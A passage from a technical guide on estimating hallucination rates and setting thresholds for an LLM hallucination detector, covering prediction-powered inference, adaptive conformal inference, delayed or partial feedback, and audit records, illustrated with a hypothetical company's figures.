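Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary PPI. PPI++ picks the value with the smallest variance, which is about 0.27 for the company. Their variance formulas give these standard errors for 400 random labels at a true rate of 5%:

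| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.1 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, with recall and FPR from the 400 labels | 2.2 points |
| PPI | 1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 1.0 points |

Ordinary PPI does worse than human labels alone, because the detector disagrees with annotators on 10.5% of answers when only 5% are hallucinated. PPI++ does slightly better than human labels alone, by about as much as adding 95 labels would. If the detector had the recall of 0.69 and FPR of 0.03 that Perplexity's decision model had on RAGTruth, PPI++ would make the 400 labels as useful as about 600. Lee and colleagues also found limited benefits from the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for the Rogan-Gladen correction to beat using the same number of human labels directly.

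*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites evidence that PPI can do worse than ordinary inference when there are very few labels, and the paper's software requires at least 15. At a 5% hallucination rate, a random sample of 15 has a 46% chance of containing no hallucinations, so the company needs far more than 15 labels.

Human labels may also cover smaller units than the measure a team wants. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts PPI to a search metric computed for each query from labels on individual documents. A company that labels claims but flags whole answers has a similar mismatch.

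#### When the judge's errors differ

PPI assumes that the judge's average error is the same on the labelled answers as on the rest. Suppose annotators skip long documents, and the judge's FPR is 0.05 on the answers they label but 0.10 over all traffic. If the true hallucination rate is 5% in both groups and recall is also the same, PPI would estimate the rate at 9.75%. A larger sample chosen in the same way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

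Lee and colleagues show that PPI is also biased when the hallucination rate differs between the two sets, even if recall and FPR are the same. In the company's validation data, the flag rate exceeded the hallucination rate by 4 points. PPI subtracts those 4 points from the deployment flag rate and gives 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate, while the Rogan-Gladen correction gives 5%. PPI therefore needs labels from a random sample of current traffic, while Rogan-Gladen can use old labels as long as recall and FPR have not changed.

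Neither Rogan-Gladen nor PPI++ can rely on old labels if a new generator has changed the judge's error rates. In Fiedler's biology test, one model was 4.8 points more accurate than the other. Rogan-Gladen with shared error rates estimated that it was 22 to 33 points less accurate, depending on the judge. PPI++ with labels from each model correctly identified it as more accurate, but estimated the difference at 13 to 15 points. Replacing the judge requires less new labelling than replacing the generator, because a team can run the new judge on answers it has already labelled.

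### Adaptive conformal inference

A team that receives labels continuously can adjust its threshold after each one. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple way to do this. For a recall target, each step is one hallucinated answer:

next α = current α + γ × (target miss rate − miss)

Here "miss" is 1 if the detector missed the hallucination and 0 if it caught it, γ is the step size, and the current α replaces the fixed one in the conformal rank rule. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 in their experiments. With that step size, a 10% target and the company's 200 validation hallucinations, four steps might go as follows:

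| New hallucination | Change in α | α afterwards | Rank of threshold (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.1000 | 20 |
| Missed | −0.0045 | 0.0955 | 19 |
| Caught | +0.0005 | 0.0960 | 19 |
| Missed | −0.0045 | 0.0915 | 18 |
| Caught | +0.0005 | 0.0920 | 18 |

Each missed hallucination lowers the threshold, and nine caught hallucinations offset one miss, so α stays level when the detector misses one hallucination in ten. If α falls below 0, the detector flags everything until α recovers. If α rises above 1, the detector flags nothing.

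Gibbs and Candès prove that after T steps, for any sequence of data,

|average miss rate − target| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ × T)

where α₁ is the starting value. This requires neither exchangeability nor any particular kind of shift, but it can take a very long time to become useful. After the company's 500 deployed hallucinations, the limit is 36 percentage points. Bringing it down to 2 points would take about 9,050 hallucinations, or 181,000 answers. A step size of 0.05 would reduce the limit after 500 hallucinations to 3.8 points, but three misses in a row would then take α from 0.10 to below 0.

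The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so recall could be very low in the week after a release and high for months afterwards. Like the fixed conformal bound, the guarantee allows recall to differ between document types and does not limit false alarms. In practice, the method can adapt much faster than the guarantee requires. Gibbs and Candès applied it to stock-price volatility, where fixed conformal thresholds failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version kept its error rate over two-year windows within the range expected by chance.

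### Late feedback

Annotators may take days to label an answer. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a version in which each result updates the α used a fixed number of steps later. With a delay of 20 steps, this is equivalent to running 20 interleaved sequences, each updated from only a twentieth of the data. For 500 hallucinations and a step size of 0.05, the paper's limit on the deviation with this delay is 76 percentage points.

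A team can largely avoid this problem by keeping one threshold and updating it as each result arrives. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for this approach, which adjusts the score threshold directly. With scores between 0 and 1 and the same delay and step size, the bound is about 8 points. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) extends a related guarantee to cases where misses are discovered sooner than correct decisions, as might happen when users complain.

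Whether a labelling delay matters depends on how quickly conditions change. El Halabi and Brandt divide the delay by the time over which past errors remain informative. In their simulations, this ratio predicted performance well when errors drifted gradually and less well when the process switched between regimes. A one-week delay is tolerable if the company's documents change every few months. If the mix of questions changes daily, the labels are out of date when they arrive, and a domain-specific threshold would be more useful than faster updates.

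### Feedback only on flagged answers

Many companies review only flagged answers, so they never see a miss. Adaptive conformal inference then makes matters worse, because every hallucination that reviewers confirm counts as a catch and raises α by 0.0005. If α started at a 10% miss rate, it would reach about 0.30 after 500 hallucinations. If scores did not shift, true recall would fall from 0.90 to about 0.70 while the recorded miss rate stayed at zero.

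The company can fix this by also labelling a random share of unflagged answers and dividing each update by the answer's chance of being labelled. If it labels 5% of unflagged answers, every miss it finds counts 20 times. At γ = 0.005, one miss would then move α from 0.10 to 0.01, which is too abrupt for a live system. The company could use a smaller step, label more answers just below the threshold, or update once a week from weighted totals. If a week's labels included 400 confirmed catches and 5 misses from the 5% sample, the company would estimate about 100 misses and a recall of 0.80.

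Wang and Simeone apply the same weighting when annotators can keep only a limited number of cases open. Their method chooses at random which cases to follow and for how long, so the chance of losing a label is known. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* describes an older result that conformal predictors remain valid in the long run even when a "lazy" teacher labels only every tenth item, for example. This schedule works because it does not depend on the detector's decision, unlike a policy of reviewing only flagged answers.

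In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026) go further and assume that the system never learns whether its decisions were right. At random moments, it asks for a label instead of deciding, and uses that label to evaluate every candidate threshold. For 10,000 answers, they recommend requesting labels for about 4.6%, or 464. Their guarantee covers hallucinated and correct answers together, so the company would still need to measure misses among hallucinated answers separately.

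User ratings are not a reliable substitute for this audit, because a user who hasn't read the documents may approve a fluent hallucination. This could affect the method in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025), which learns only from signals such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down when a language model should decline to answer. The company can use complaints to find misses, but it cannot estimate recall from them without knowing how often users notice and report errors.

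### When to audit again

Godbole and Jia urge teams to check a detector against human labels for each new domain and generating system. The table extends that advice to other changes, some of which require no new labels.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| New generator or generation prompt | Label flagged and unflagged answers from the new version |
| New retriever, reranker, passage count or chunk size | Do the same, and check for truncated answers |
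| New document collection | Label a sample from it before applying the common threshold |
| New language | Check that the detector still ranks answers well, then set a threshold for that language |
| New detector, judge version, judge prompt or claim splitter | Rerun it on stored labelled answers and choose the threshold again |
| New labelling instructions | Relabel some of the old answers |
| New costs of misses or reviews | Recalculate the threshold from the existing probabilities |
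| Unexplained change in flag rate or score histogram | Audit flagged and unflagged answers |
| No known change for several months | Run a small random audit |

For batches of 10,000 answers and an expected flag rate of 13.5%, chance alone would rarely take the rate outside 12.5% to 14.5%. The company could set an alarm at those limits and run regular audits to catch changes that don't affect the flag rate. It should also score a fixed set of stored answers every week. If those scores change, the detector or judge has changed, even if its provider has not announced an update.

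A threshold is hard to interpret later without a record of how the team chose it. Sarmah and colleagues, who adapt risk-management practice from finance, start with the application's possible harms and the errors its stakeholders will accept, so the record should include the reason for the target. Fiedler recommends reporting whether an estimated rate is raw or corrected, which models supplied the labels, and which sources of uncertainty the interval covers. For the company's chosen threshold, the record might contain:

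| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Target | Recall of at least 0.80, with the reason and the person who approved it |
| Threshold | Its value, the direction of the scores and the calibration constants |
| Labelled sample | 200 hallucinated and 800 supported answers, with dates, sources and sampling weights |
| Measured rates | Recall 0.80 (0.74–0.85) and FPR 0.10 (0.08–0.12), overall and by document type |
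| Expected traffic | Flag rate of 13.5% at a hallucination rate of 5%, with the estimation method and interval |
| Versions | Detector, judge prompt, claim splitter, generator, retriever settings and document collection |
| Labelling standard | Instructions, number of annotators and rule for resolving disagreements |
| Next audit | Date, flag-rate limits and events that would bring it forward |

The company should store the labelled answers, their passages and their scores with this record. Without the passages, it could not test a new judge against the old labels or tell whether a later disagreement came from the detector or the annotators.
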